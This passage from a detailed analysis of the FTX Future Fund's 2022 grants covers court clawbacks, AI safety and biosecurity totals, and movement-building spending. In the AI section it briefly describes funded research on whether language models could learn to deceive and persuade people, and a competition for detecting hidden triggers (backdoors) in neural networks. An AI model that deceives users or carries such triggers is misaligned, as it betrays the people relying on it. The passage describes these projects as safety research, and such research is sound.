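Effective Ventures may account for more than a third of the $70 million. It was then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several other projects. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, announced that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. They kept the money from earlier years, which a reader citing the court filings put at about a tenth of all they had received. The $70 million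 probably includes the settlement, because Robinson announced it five months before the examiner's report.

The settlement shows that a great deal of money reached effective altruist organisations in 2022. The settlement is almost twice the $13.9 million that the Future Fund had promised to the Centre for Effective Altruism. But Robinson's figure combines all of FTX's giving to all the projects, so it does not show how much of that grant had been paid.

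BERI, a non-profit that supports university researchers working on existential risk, also returned all of its FTX money after settlement proceedings. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small AI safety group, announced without being asked that it planned to return its full $1.25 million grant and would set the money aside in the meantime. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC wrote that the grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if not legally, though it might reconsider returning it if customers unexpectedly got everything back. ARC acknowledged that its decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace the money.

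People with small grants had a harder time knowing what to do. Open Philanthropy knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money, and it could not tell what the lawyers' cut-off was. The amounts were significant for those people, but the fund's grants of that size had totaled only about $2 million by June, so the estate could have given up on all of them without much effect on its recoveries.

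#### Court cases since 2024

The estate sued more often after the examiner's report. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, counted over thirty lawsuits that it filed within a few days in November 2024, including several against political committees and non-profits.

The later cases have added little to what is known about the Future Fund. In July 2025 the estate dropped six suits over $28.75 million in political donations, according to Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*, but the fund made no such donations. The next month a judge rejected a former customer's claim for nearly $700,000 because the customer had not shown that money donated to FTX's charity was later clawed back.

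Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX employee, wanted $650,000 in bonus pay that the estate owed him to go to 1Day Sooner, which had received money from the Future Fund. The bankruptcy court allowed it, but Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reports that the trust acting for FTX's creditors appealed in January 2026. The money would be a new payment to the charity out of the bankruptcy, not a late instalment from the Future Fund or a recovery of one.

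The $70 million from May 2024 therefore remains the most useful figure for recoveries. Projects did not necessarily lose that much, because other donors covered some of the losses. Effective Ventures paid part of its settlement with money that other donors gave or agreed to reassign, and Open Philanthropy took over some of the grants that the Future Fund could no longer pay.

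## Artificial intelligence: $20 million by June, perhaps $32 million by August

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had approved 76 AI grants and investments worth about $20 million. Stephen McAleese, who has compiled yearly totals of AI safety funding from grant databases, estimated that the fund's AI commitments had reached about $32 million by the start of August. The June figure is reliable, although about a quarter of it went to a recipient the fund had not named by late July, probably the Center for AI Safety. The August figure depends on McAleese's own classifications. AI made up about 15% of the fund's commitments in June and between 15% and 19% in August. Counting only AI safety, strictly defined, would lower the June share to 10%.

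### Why regrantors gave AI so much more than staff did

| Channel | AI grants | Share of the channel's grants | AI money | Share of the channel's money | Average AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 | 36% | $11M | 35% | about $180,000 |
| Open call | 15 | 22% | $5M | 19% | about $330,000 |
| Staff-led grants | 1 | 4% | $5M | 7% | about $5M |

Regrantors gave AI five times as large a share of their money as staff did. The $5 million regrant to Ought widens this gap. Without it, AI's share of regranted money would be 23% ($6 million of $26 million), not much more than in the open call. The gap also appears in the number of grants, which Ought barely affects. More than a third of regrants were for AI, compared with one of the 25 staff-led grants.

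This doesn't mean that the staff cared less about AI, since they mostly made very large grants. When it announced the programme, the Future Fund asked regrantors to find talented people and help them get started, and suggested that they might offer a big prize for solving a specific problem in their own field. AI safety suited both. A promising student could start work with a few months' salary, and a researcher could set a technical problem that others would compete to solve.

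The fund also chose the regrantors, so their preferences partly reflected its choices. If a third of them worked on AI, it would be unsurprising that a third of the money went to AI. Outsiders can't check this because the fund kept the regrantors' names private.

The open call brought in fewer unfamiliar AI projects than the staff had hoped. In its June report, the FTX Future Fund gave one example, Lionel Levine, a Cornell University mathematician who applied to work on AI alignment.

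### Rebuilding the $20 million from the July list

The fund did not publish a list of the 76 AI grants. The 27 July copy of its public lists does not label grants by area, so readers have to sort the 112 entries by hand to find out what the $20 million paid for.

Thirty-three of them are mainly about AI, judging by their descriptions, and they total $13,419,600. That includes work on alignment, AI policy and research using language models. It excludes general support for effective altruism and projects in which AI was one subject among several. The most borderline exclusion is a $320,000 grant to ALTER, an Israeli research and advocacy group that planned to work on both AI safety and biological risk. Counting it would bring the total to $13.7 million.

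| Channel | AI grants reported in June | AI grants found on the July list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60, for $11M | 21, for $8.5M | 39, for $2M to $3M |
| Open call | 15, for $5M | 12, for $4.9M | 3, for at most $0.6M |
| Staff-led grants | 1, for $5M | none | 1, for about $5M |
| All | 76, for $20M | 33, for $13.4M | 43, for $6M to $7M |

The public lists did not separate open-call grants from staff-led ones. But staff had made only one AI grant, of about $5 million, so any smaller AI grant on the main page must have come from the open call, unless the fund approved it in July.

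The open call grants closely match the reported figures. The 12 grants found by hand are three fewer than reported, and their total of $4.88 million rounds to the reported $5 million. The other three could have been the grants to ALTER, BERI and EffiSciences, a French student group. Those three total $555,000, which would bring the sum to about $5.4 million and still round to $5 million.

Most of the missing AI regrants must have been small, and they include many of the student grants. But some must have been much larger. Across all areas, the fund's unnamed grants of under $50,000 averaged about $14,000, and 39 grants of that size would total little more than $500,000, which is too little to explain the whole difference.

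One of the missing regrants may be the $1.25 million grant that ARC later planned to return, which matches no entry on the July list. If it was a regrant approved by mid-June, the other 38 missing regrants averaged between about $20,000 and $45,000, which is normal for grants to individuals. The fund might instead have approved ARC's grant later in the summer.

### What the named grants paid for

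| Type of work | Grants | Amount | Share of named AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's research assistant | 1 | $5.0M | 37% |
| University research | 7 | $4.0M | 30% |
| Other research, forecasting and writing | 5 | $1.3M | 9% |
| Courses, coaching and other training | 6 | $1.2M | 9% |
| AI policy | 2 | $1.0M | 8% |
| Prizes and competitions | 6 | $0.6M | 5% |
| Salaries and study costs for individuals | 6 | $0.2M | 2% |

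#### Ought

The fund was interested in Ought's research assistant, Elicit, as a way for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge.

Developers often train AI systems on outcomes, rewarding answers that look good. This is risky when nobody can tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. A process-based system instead works through steps that people can understand, and its developers train it to do each step properly. A literature review is a convenient test because finding papers, extracting their results and comparing them are separate steps that a person can check.

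This could count as safety research because the same method might later help people supervise much more capable systems. But Elicit was also a useful product, and a better research assistant speeds up many kinds of research, including research that makes AI more powerful. The $5 million would have paid for product development as well as for testing the idea.

#### University research

University researchers received three quarters of the AI money identified in the open call. The largest grant was $1.5 million to Cornell for Lionel Levine, in the mathematics department, to work on alignment theory with his students and collaborators. Open Philanthropy also gave $342,645 for his alignment research.

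Anca Dragan, at the University of California, Berkeley, was to receive $800,000 for research on how AI systems learn what people value. A system that learns from human behaviour can learn a pattern that only coincides with what people want. For example, a household robot that has only seen people clear the table in the evening might learn to clear it whenever it gets dark, even if they are still eating. Dragan's project was to develop algorithms that interact with people to find out what causes their preferences, so that the system would still behave well in new situations.

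Sergey Levine, also at Berkeley, was to receive $600,000 to study whether language models could learn to deceive and persuade people. The project combined language models with offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions and their results. Given a record of conversations and a goal such as making a sale, a model could learn which statements helped achieve that goal, whether true or false.

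Two smaller grants were for checking AI systems. The fund committed $380,000 for Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge to train versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helped non-experts judge the arguments correctly. It committed $280,000 for Daniel Brown at the University of Utah to develop efficient tests of whether an AI system's values match a person's.

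#### Training, surveys and prizes

The ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week course, had places for up to 100 students. At its maximum of $490,000, it would have cost $4,900 per student. AI Safety Camp was to receive $290,000, partly for its two directors' salaries. AI Safety Support was to receive $200,000 for coaching, events and research training.

The fund promised AI Impacts, a research group, up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that had asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The new survey would help people decide how urgent AI safety was and how much to spend on it, though it would not directly make any system safer.

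The fund encouraged regrantors to set problems in their own fields, and five of the six prizes and competitions came from regrantors. The other came through the main grants page. The largest of the six, at $250,000, was for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Larger models usually do better, so an exception can reveal a conflict between what training rewards and what people want. For example, a larger model might repeat a popular misconception more reliably because it is better at imitating what people write.

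Another $155,000 was for a competition to train AI players in Minecraft using human feedback. The Trojan Detection Challenge offered $50,000 for ways of finding hidden triggers in neural networks. A network with such a trigger behaves normally until it receives a particular input, such as an image with a small pattern in the corner, and then does something its users did not expect. Such competitions could be a cheap way to attract researchers, since many teams might work on a problem while the sponsor paid only the winners.

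#### Individuals

The list also names six people who were to receive a total of $232,600, or about $39,000 each, for their own research or study. David Xu's grant was $50,000 for six months of AI safety research, and Andi Peng's was $42,600 for four months of salary and computing time. Ought's grant would have paid for almost 130 grants of that average size. The public list understates how common grants to individuals were because it leaves out many of the smallest ones.

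### Who received the unnamed $5 million

The best candidate for the missing staff-led grant is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does technical research and helps new people enter the field. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center in 2022, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX's new managers filed the motion in October 2023 to get information about the payments and any related contracts.

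PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), citing the same filing, reports that the Center received the money between May and September 2022. Those dates fit the staff's one AI grant, which they had approved by the end of June. Payments could have begun shortly before the June report and continued over the summer.

The amount also roughly fits. A grant that the fund rounded to $5 million must have been less than $5.5 million, so at least $1 million of the Center's money came from elsewhere. Up to $490,000 of that could have been for the ML Safety Scholars Program, which the Center ran. The remaining $500,000 or more may have come from other regrants, a later grant or another part of FTX.

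No other known AI recipient is about the right size. ARC's grant was far too small, and FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic was far too large and did not come from the fund. A grant of around $5 million would also have been reasonable for the Center at the time. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November, the month that FTX collapsed. Its short description of the grant doesn't mention FTX, so it is unclear whether the grant was meant to replace FTX's money.

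The Center is therefore probably the missing recipient, but a contract or a later copy of the fund's grant page could show otherwise. FTX's managers had tried to avoid a subpoena, but according to the filing, the Center refused to account for the transfers voluntarily. A phone call in August 2023 and emails in October did not resolve the matter.

If the identification is right, the missing grant was clearly for AI safety. This affects AI's share, because a quarter of the fund's AI money would otherwise have no known purpose.

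### From $20 million to $32 million

McAleese based his estimate on the Future Fund's own grant database and counted grants from February up to 1 August 2022. He stopped there because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and he understood that many donations made in the three months before the filing had to be returned.

The cut-off is rough, because FTX's estate also pursued older donations and Effective Ventures gave back everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The $32 million is therefore not an estimate of what AI groups could keep. McAleese warned that the figure could be too high if the fund had failed to pay many of the grants.

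He aimed to count only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and excluded work on unemployment, privacy, fairness and disinformation. On paper, his definition is narrower than the fund's, which also covered AI policy. His total should therefore have been lower than the fund's, so the extra $12 million would have to come from new grants.

To reach $32 million by August, the fund would have had to commit $12 million to AI in July, more than twice the roughly $5 million a month it had approved between its launch and the end of June. If the fund's overall total had reached $210 million by 1 September, it was committing between $7 million and $9 million a week over the summer, or roughly $30 million to $40 million in July. AI would have had to receive 30% to 40% of that. Regrantors gave AI about that share, but they accounted for only a quarter of the growth in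 the fund's total that summer, so the fund would probably also have needed to make one or two large new AI grants.

The known recipients would account for less than $3 million of the $12 million difference, even if ARC's grant was new in July and so was everything the Center for AI Safety is known to have received beyond its $5 million. All five of the grants McAleese gave as examples were already in the June report.

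#### Could he have counted more things as AI?

McAleese may have applied his definition more loosely than he described it. Six grants on the July list have some connection with AI but may have counted towards other areas in June:

- $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety
- $500,000 to Public Editor, which used machine learning to label errors in news articles
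- $320,000 to ALTER
- $190,000 for student journalists to write about AI safety, biosecurity and meat substitutes
- $135,000 to EffiSciences
- $100,000 to BERI

Together they come to about $3.2 million. Counting them all would raise the June total to $23 million and leave $9 million for new grants in July, which is more plausible than the $12 million left without them.

The $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy seems unlikely to explain the rest of the difference. If McAleese had counted it and those six grants as AI safety, he could have reached almost $32 million from the July list alone. But the public description of Longview's grant mentions global priorities research and nuclear weapons policy, not AI, and he put the total for February to June at about $20 million.

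The fund's later lists could have included enough new AI grants to account for McAleese's figure. A forum user who added up archived copies from October and November 2022 got $132.7 million. That total covers only named grants, whereas the June total of $132 million also included grants with unnamed recipients. Named grants had come to $91 million in July, so the fund had since added about $41 million. For McAleese's figure to be right, about $19 million of that would have to be for AI. About $6 million or $7 million could have been June grants whose recipients the fund named later, and the other $12 million would be new.

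#### The New York Times count

The New York Times found that the fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which summarises the newspaper's reporting. This supports a total of around $30 million, although the Times and McAleese probably relied on the same public database. The Times was writing after FTX's collapse and could have included grants from August, but its figure was $2 million lower than McAleese's, so the two must have classified at least a few grants differently.

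The Times article adds that $6 million of this was for reducing harm from large language models, such as misinformation. That figure probably refers to the grants to Ought, Sergey Levine and Recchia, which add up to $5.98 million, more than 80% of it for Ought's research assistant. If the figure does refer to these grants, a reader could easily think that the fund had spent $6 million mainly on stopping AI misinformation, when it had spent very little on that.

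New grants probably explain most of the increase from $20 million to $32 million. But without McAleese's classification of each grant, a safer estimate is that the fund had committed about $30 million to AI by late summer.

### AI's share of the total

| What counts as AI | Amount | Total used | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, without Ought, AI policy and forecasting tools | $14M | $132M | 10% |
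| June, by the fund's own label | $20M | $132M | 15% |
| June, with AI-related grants from other areas | $23M | $132M | 17% |
| Named grants on the July list | $13.4M | $91.3M | 15% |
| McAleese's estimate, against the total on 1 September | $32M | $210M | 15% |
| McAleese's estimate, against a rough total for 1 August | $32M | $170M | 19% |
| McAleese's estimate, against the total in the press | $32M | $160M | 20% |

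The 10% figure leaves out four grants: $5 million to Ought; $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on immigration and AI policy; $230,000 to train language models to make forecasts in the style of a prediction market; and $35,000 for a policy retreat. Most people in the field would be less strict, since they usually count policy as part of AI safety. Including Ought's grant alone raises the share to 14%.

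The 10% figure also holds only if the unnamed staff-led grant was for safety. If the money went to something else, such as a company building AI products, the strict share would be about 7%. The Center for AI Safety's court case is relevant to the fund's totals mainly for this reason.

For August, AI's share depends more on which total is used than on how AI is defined. Fortune's $160 million probably left out regrants, but McAleese's $32 million for AI includes them, so the resulting share of 20% is too high. The $210 million total includes grants from all of August, but McAleese stopped counting at the start of the month, so 15% is too low. The fund gave no total for 1 August, but if the total grew steadily between the end of June and 1 September, it would have been about $170 million on that date, which makes AI's share 19%. With the Times's AI figure of $30 million, the share would be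 18%.

These figures exclude any money from the fund's largest general grants that would have supported AI work. The Centre for Effective Altruism, Longview Philanthropy and the Atlas Fellowship were to receive $34 million between them, and some of the students and researchers they supported would have gone on to work on AI. Each tenth of that money attributed to AI raises AI's share of the June total by two to three percentage points. The public descriptions give no basis for choosing a fraction, so any AI share much above 20% is a guess about what those organisations would have done with the money.

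## Biosecurity: $30 million, much of it invested in companies

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had approved 30 biosecurity grants and investments worth $30 million, 50% more than it had approved for AI. About $17 million of that was for investments in companies that the fund named. The fund probably also invested in the vaccine start-up Alvea, which would raise that figure to about $23 million. Almost all of the fund's AI money was for grants, so it probably gave much less in grants for biosecurity than for AI.

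### Why fewer grants came to more money

| Channel | Biosecurity | Average | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led grants | 3, for $18M | $6M | 1, for $5M | $5M |
| Open call | 16, for $12M | $750,000 | 15, for $5M | $330,000 |
| Regranting | 11, for $1M | $90,000 | 60, for $11M | $180,000 |
| All | 30, for $30M | $1M | 76, for $20M | $260,000 |

AI had more grants than biosecurity only because of regranting. In the other two channels, biosecurity had more commitments than AI (19 compared with 16) and about three times as much money.

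Regrantors' budgets started at $100,000, which could pay a student or policy researcher for a year but would fund little work in a vaccine laboratory. Most of the biosecurity regrants whose recipients are known were for one person's work, such as $175,000 for Braden Leach, a law graduate, and $150,000 for Moncef Slaoui to write a memoir covering his time running Operation Warp Speed, the American government's Covid-19 vaccine programme.

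A few very large commitments also raise the biosecurity average. The July list has 19 entries that are mainly about biosecurity, and their median is $400,000, twice the $200,000 median for the 33 AI entries. The rest of the fourfold gap in averages comes from the largest investments and from the many small AI grants that the fund left off the list.

### What the money was for

The six largest named commitments come to $19.35 million, almost two thirds of the area.

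| Recipient | Amount | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixNano | $10M | Investment | Early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine against all variants |
| AVECRIS | $3.6M | Investment | DNA vaccines that could be made in many places |
| Sherlock Biosciences | $2M | Investment | Diagnostic tests adaptable to new pathogens |
| Khalil Lab, Boston University | $1.55M | Grant | Rapid production of antibodies |
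| SecureBio | $1.2M | Grant | DNA screening, early warning and protective equipment |
| Piezo Therapeutics | $1M | Investment | A new way to deliver mRNA vaccines |

#### Vaccines, tests and treatments

Most Covid-19 vaccines teach the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The spike changes as the virus mutates, so a vaccine matched to one variant protects less well against later ones. HelixNano wanted to make a vaccine that would keep working against new variants. The fund's $10 million was for preclinical studies (tests in the laboratory and in animals) and a Phase 1 trial, a small first test in people that mainly checks safety.

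This investment was a debatable fit for a fund devoted to humanity's long-term prospects. By 2022 Covid-19 was clearly not going to end civilisation, and large drug companies were already selling vaccines against it. The better argument for the investment is that a method effective against many variants of one virus might also help against related viruses nobody has seen yet.

AVECRIS and Piezo were working on how to make and deliver vaccines. AVECRIS was developing a DNA-based vaccine platform, which it hoped would let many places produce their own doses instead of waiting for a few large factories. Piezo wanted to deliver mRNA vaccines without the tiny fat particles that usually carry the fragile mRNA into cells. The fund hoped this would make vaccines safer, cheaper and easier to produce in bulk.

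Sherlock's tests use CRISPR, a system in which a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching genetic sequence. When the enzyme finds its target in a sample, it also cuts other molecules included in the test, which produces a signal. To test for a new pathogen, designers mainly have to change the guide. Part of Sherlock's money was for paper tests that would work in places without electricity.

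The Khalil Lab was to develop a cheap way of generating antibodies that neutralise a disease. Doctors can give antibodies directly to patients, which could help in the months before a vaccine is ready.

#### Deliberate attacks, protective equipment and treaties

SecureBio, founded around the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on pandemic prevention, was the largest named recipient concerned with deliberate attacks. Part of its grant was for getting every company that sells made-to-order DNA to compare orders with the sequences of known threats, so that it can refuse dangerous ones. Somebody could use such DNA to build a dangerous virus, and would need only one supplier that doesn't screen its orders. The grant was also for an early warning system and for getting protective equipment to essential workers.

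Four smaller commitments, totaling $1.09 million, were for equipment and sterilisation:

- $500,000 for Greg Liu at Virginia Tech to develop a very thin polymer film for protective clothing
- $250,000 for Emilio Alarcón at the University of Ottawa to develop plastic surfaces that kill microbes under visible light
- $200,000, as an investment, for Michael Robkin's simple protective equipment, meant to be better than disposable masks and cheaper than N95s
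- $140,000 for Justin Mares to study whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses

These would not depend on identifying the pathogen first. A good mask works against a virus on the day it appears, while a vaccine takes months to develop at best. Yet the fund committed more than 13 times as much to HelixNano, AVECRIS and Piezo as to these four projects. This may simply be because masks are cheaper to develop than vaccines.

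The main grants for strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention were $485,000 to MITRE, which turned the money down, and $400,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy organisation. The Council also planned to promote a centre that could respond quickly to outbreaks.

Hardly any of the money in the named grants was for recovery from catastrophe, the other half of the area's remit. The clearest example of a recovery grant is $32,000 for Tereza Flidrova to take a master's degree in architecture because she was interested in building shelters for civilisation.

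### Alvea and the rest of the $30 million

The July list includes only about $22.8 million of biosecurity money and omits at least one of the three staff-led commitments, probably Alvea. In December 2022 the Financial Times published a list of investments by FTX and Alameda, which The Block's *Analysis of Alameda's and FTX's Venture Portfolio* (2022) puts at about $5.3 billion across 473 deals. The Financial Times list marks a $6 million stake in Alvea as a foundation investment, like the $10 million in HelixNano. Those two and Sherlock's $2 million add up to the $18 million that staff had committed.

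The match isn't proof, because the total would still round to $18 million if the Khalil Lab's $1.55 million replaced Sherlock's $2 million. A foundation label also doesn't show that the Future Fund made the investment. The same list labels $10 million in Wave, a mobile money company, as a foundation investment, but the fund's June figures cannot include it, because Economic Growth, the natural area for it, totaled only $7 million.

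If Alvea belongs in this category, 20 of the 30 biosecurity commitments are known, and they total $28.8 million. Seven of the other ten would be regrants, and three would be from the open call. Those three might include a $1 million investment in Confirm Solutions, which was writing software to speed up clinical trials, although the fund could have counted that under Economic Growth instead.

Open Philanthropy invested in Alvea at the same time. Its *Alvea* records $5 million in May 2022 for a platform to develop and deploy medicines for pandemics. This supports the Future Fund staff's suspicion that other funders would have largely paid for the best staff-led projects anyway.

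### What investments do to the comparison with AI

Unlike a grant, an investment can return money for the funder to spend again. If the fund had eventually recovered the $10 million it invested in HelixNano, it would have lost only the use of the money in the meantime. If the company had failed, the investment would have cost as much as a $10 million grant.

An investment can also attract other money. Open Philanthropy said it invested in the drug developer VasoRX in the hope that early research would help the company raise money from others for a human trial. But a company with a promising product might have found investors without a philanthropist's help. This is less likely for pandemic products, which may have few buyers until an outbreak, but it is still a bigger concern for HelixNano's Covid-19 vaccine than for a university laboratory with nothing to sell.

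The five investments the fund named in this area (HelixNano, AVECRIS, Sherlock, Piezo and Robkin) total $16.8 million, or 56% of the $30 million. Adding Alvea brings the total to $22.8 million, or 76%. By contrast, all 33 AI commitments on the July list seem to be grants, and the unnamed $5 million for AI probably went to a non-profit.

| What is counted, as of June 2022 | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
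| All grants and investments | $30M | $20M |
| Without HelixNano | $20M | $20M |
| Without the largest known commitment in each area | $20M | $15M |
| Without the five named investments | $13M | $20M |
| Without those five and Alvea | $7M | $20M |

The HelixNano commitment alone accounts for biosecurity's lead over AI. Without it, the two totals are too close to rank using the fund's rounded figures. That comparison favors AI, though, because it removes the largest commitment from biosecurity alone. If Ought's $5 million is also removed from AI, biosecurity is ahead again.

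Leaving out all investments makes a bigger difference, since AI then received between one and a half and almost three times as much as biosecurity. But this goes too far, because it treats the investments as if they had cost nothing. Young biotechnology companies often fail, and a philanthropic investor might accept worse odds than a commercial one. If the fund had expected to get back 44% of the $22.8 million, biosecurity would have cost it about $20 million, the same as AI. If it had expected to get back less, biosecurity would still have cost more than AI. The fund published no estimate of what it expected to recover, so the $30 million is best understood as the amount it put into biosecurity, with the cost somewhere between $7 million and $30 million.

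If HelixNano's vaccine had succeeded, the profit would have gone to Alameda, a trading firm, and the fund would have had more to give away only if Alameda had passed the profit on to the foundation. The published list of investments shows HelixNano's $10 million as a convertible note, a loan that usually turns into shares when a company next raises money. The lender was Alameda's venture capital company, which also held the $500 million stake in Anthropic. After the bankruptcy, any value left in the HelixNano stake would presumably go to FTX's creditors.

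### Why the open call did better here

The FTX Future Fund compared its open call with its expectations under six aims and singled out biosecurity under only one, which was to find projects that the staff might not otherwise have considered. On that aim, the call did as well as expected in biosecurity and worse in other areas. Under the other aims, the staff did not report, for example, that biosecurity applicants were better at starting projects that could grow very large or that their applications took less time to assess.

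The staff's six biosecurity examples were the four equipment and sterilisation projects and the two largest grants concerning biological weapons. These total just under $2 million, about a sixth of the open call's biosecurity commitments. The staff also named Esvelt, whose work SecureBio carries out, under the separate aim of attracting ambitious proposals from effective altruists that the fund would not otherwise have considered. Adding SecureBio's $1.2 million brings the total to about $3.2 million, roughly a quarter of the open call's biosecurity money.

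One likely reason for the difference from AI is that useful biosecurity work already existed in many fields that had little to do with effective altruism. A polymer chemist could apply with a project close to their existing work. Alignment research, by contrast, was a small field in 2022, and the staff and their advisers probably knew many of the people in it. The staff also complained that many applicants had forced their projects into the fund's areas of interest. That must have been harder with a plan for a better mask than with a vague proposal about the future of AI.

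### What happened after November 2022

#### HelixNano

After FTX collapsed, Kahn asked HelixNano about the money but got no reply. The list of investments Alameda had already made includes the $10 million note, which suggests that the money had been paid.

The vaccine took much longer than HelixNano had hoped. The company had switched from cancer treatments to Covid-19 vaccines in March 2020, when it had six employees. Its co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi later told NBC Philadelphia that he expected trials to start in 2021 and thought approval was possible by early 2022. An Australian ethics committee did not approve the first trial until March 2024. Sharecast's *4basebio client gets approval to start trial in Australia* reports that the vaccine, HN-0001, is an mRNA vaccine made with synthetic DNA from the British company 4basebio.

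The trial was for healthy adults who had already had a Covid-19 vaccine, according to ANZCTR's *A study to test the safety of HN-0001 SARS-CoV-2 'COVID-19' Vaccine* (2024), the official Australian registry entry. Five groups were to receive single doses of 3 to 100 micrograms of HN-0001, and a sixth was to receive Pfizer's vaccine for comparison. In each HN-0001 group, two people would get the vaccine first, in case of a bad reaction, and a safety committee would review at least seven days of results before allowing the next dose. MedPath's entry of the same title gives a target of 58 participants, about ten per group.

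The trial was still recruiting in December 2024, when HelixNano last updated the entry, and the company had posted no results there. Even good results would not have shown that the vaccine worked against all variants, because the researchers planned to measure antibodies against the strain it was matched to, a sensible first step. The entry lists HelixNano's Australian subsidiary as the only funder, so it is unclear how much of the trial FTX's money paid for.

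HelixNano survived FTX's collapse. Y Combinator's *Helix Nanotechnologies* lists it as active, with 22 staff, and describes a Covid-19 vaccine candidate for people with weakened immune systems. If this is the same vaccine, the company may have narrowed its focus to people whom existing vaccines protect poorly.

#### SecureBio and 1Day Sooner

SecureBio also had support from Open Philanthropy, which lists a $3.43 million grant for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory. The observatory looks for signs of new pathogens in genetic material from sources such as wastewater. The grant is almost three times the Future Fund's total commitment to SecureBio, and it covers only SecureBio's early warning work.

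The Future Fund gave 1Day Sooner $350,000, partly to advocate for a global pandemic insurance fund and for advance purchase commitments, which promise developers a buyer before a product is ready. 1Day Sooner's head, Josh Morrison, called the situation after FTX's collapse "definitely a mess" in a November 2022 article preserved by Longterm Wiki. The group had already received the full grant, so its immediate problem was whether it would have to return the money.

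## Effective altruism and talent programmes: the largest share

The Future Fund put more money into the effective altruism movement than into AI or biosecurity. By the end of June 2022 it had approved 61 grants worth $34 million under Effective Altruism and 18 worth $10 million under Empowering Exceptional People, its area for finding and supporting unusually talented people. Together the two areas received a third of all the money. Some of this was meant to bring people into AI safety and biosecurity, and so was indirect spending on those fields, but nobody has shown how much. The biggest grant went to a charity with two of the fund's leaders on its boards.

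### Who approved the money and what it was for

| Channel | Effective Altruism | Empowering Exceptional People | Both | Share of the channel's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led grants | 10, for $24M | 3, for $5M | 13, for $29M | 40% |
| Regranting | 41, for $7M | 10, for $3M | 51, for $10M | 32% |
| Open call | 10, for $3M | 5, for $2M | 15, for $5M | 19% |
| All | 61, for $34M | 18, for $10M | 79, for $44M | 33% |

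Staff awarded two thirds of this money, whereas regrantors awarded more than half of the money for AI. The movement's established organisations could use large sums immediately, and Beckstead already knew them. In 2016 he had led Open Philanthropy's first grants for building the movement.

| Recipient | Amount | Channel | Area of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.94M | Staff-led | Effective Altruism |
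| Atlas Fellowship | $5M | Staff-led | Probably Empowering Exceptional People |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2M | Staff-led | Probably Effective Altruism |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1M | Open call | Either |
| Effective Ideas Blog Prize | $900,000 | Staff-led | Probably Effective Altruism |
| Giving What We Can | $700,000 | Open call or staff-led | Probably Effective Altruism |

The published descriptions don't give each grant's area, but by elimination, the Centre's $13.94 million grant belongs under Effective Altruism. Only two other areas had received that much from staff. They were "Other", where the staff's only grant was Longview's, and biosecurity, where only about $8 million remained after the investment in HelixNano.

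Atlas's category is less certain, but if it were Effective Altruism, staff would have given about $5 million to other talent programmes, almost none of which appears on the July list. The combined total is $44 million either way.

The fund's grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism was for general support, so the Centre could spend it on its conferences, the movement's online forum or its help for local groups. The EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists more than $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, the Centre's main supporter, up to August 2022. The Future Fund's single grant was about 40% as large as that total.

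Atlas was new, and its founders announced in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) that about 100 students from around the world would each get a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. The scholarships alone would have cost $5 million, the same amount as the fund's grant, and Open Philanthropy was also funding Atlas. The FTX Future Fund's staff saw Atlas as a clear example of the projects with room to grow that the open call had mostly failed to attract.

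Lightcone ran LessWrong, hosted events and kept an office for effective altruist organisations. Non-trivial Pursuits planned to help students choose careers working on the world's most pressing problems. The blog prize, run with Longview's media arm, was for writing that would get more people discussing effective altruism and longtermism. Giving What We Can encourages people to donate a significant part of their income to effective charities.

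The regrants under Effective Altruism were much smaller, averaging about $170,000. They seem to have included $52,000 for an office in Zurich, $100,000 for research on legal services for the movement, and $30,000 for Fiona Pollack to spend six months supporting Harvard students who wanted to work on pressing problems. The fund also committed $100,000 to a prize for essays criticising effective altruism and $46,000 for Peter McLaughlin to research criticisms of the movement.

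The July list leaves out much of the money for effective altruism and talent programmes. Sorting the entries by hand gives about $27 million for these two areas, or $29 million with borderline cases such as the Legal Priorities Project, which does longtermist legal research. That leaves $15 million to $17 million with no named recipient, roughly two fifths of all the money missing from the list. The list is least complete for regrants, with only about 14 of the 51, worth $1.4 million of the $10 million. The missing regrants average more than $200,000, so at least a few must have been large. Lightcone may have received one of these, since its total from FTX was about $4 million, twice the amount listed.

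### Compared with earlier spending on the movement

In the comments on *Historical EA funding data*, Maule, who had compiled the data, explained donors' sudden attention to the movement's own infrastructure in 2022 by saying that FTX had already given more that year than all other funders combined in the previous two. Another commenter put the figures at $34 million from the fund and $30.4 million from everyone else in 2020 and 2021 together.

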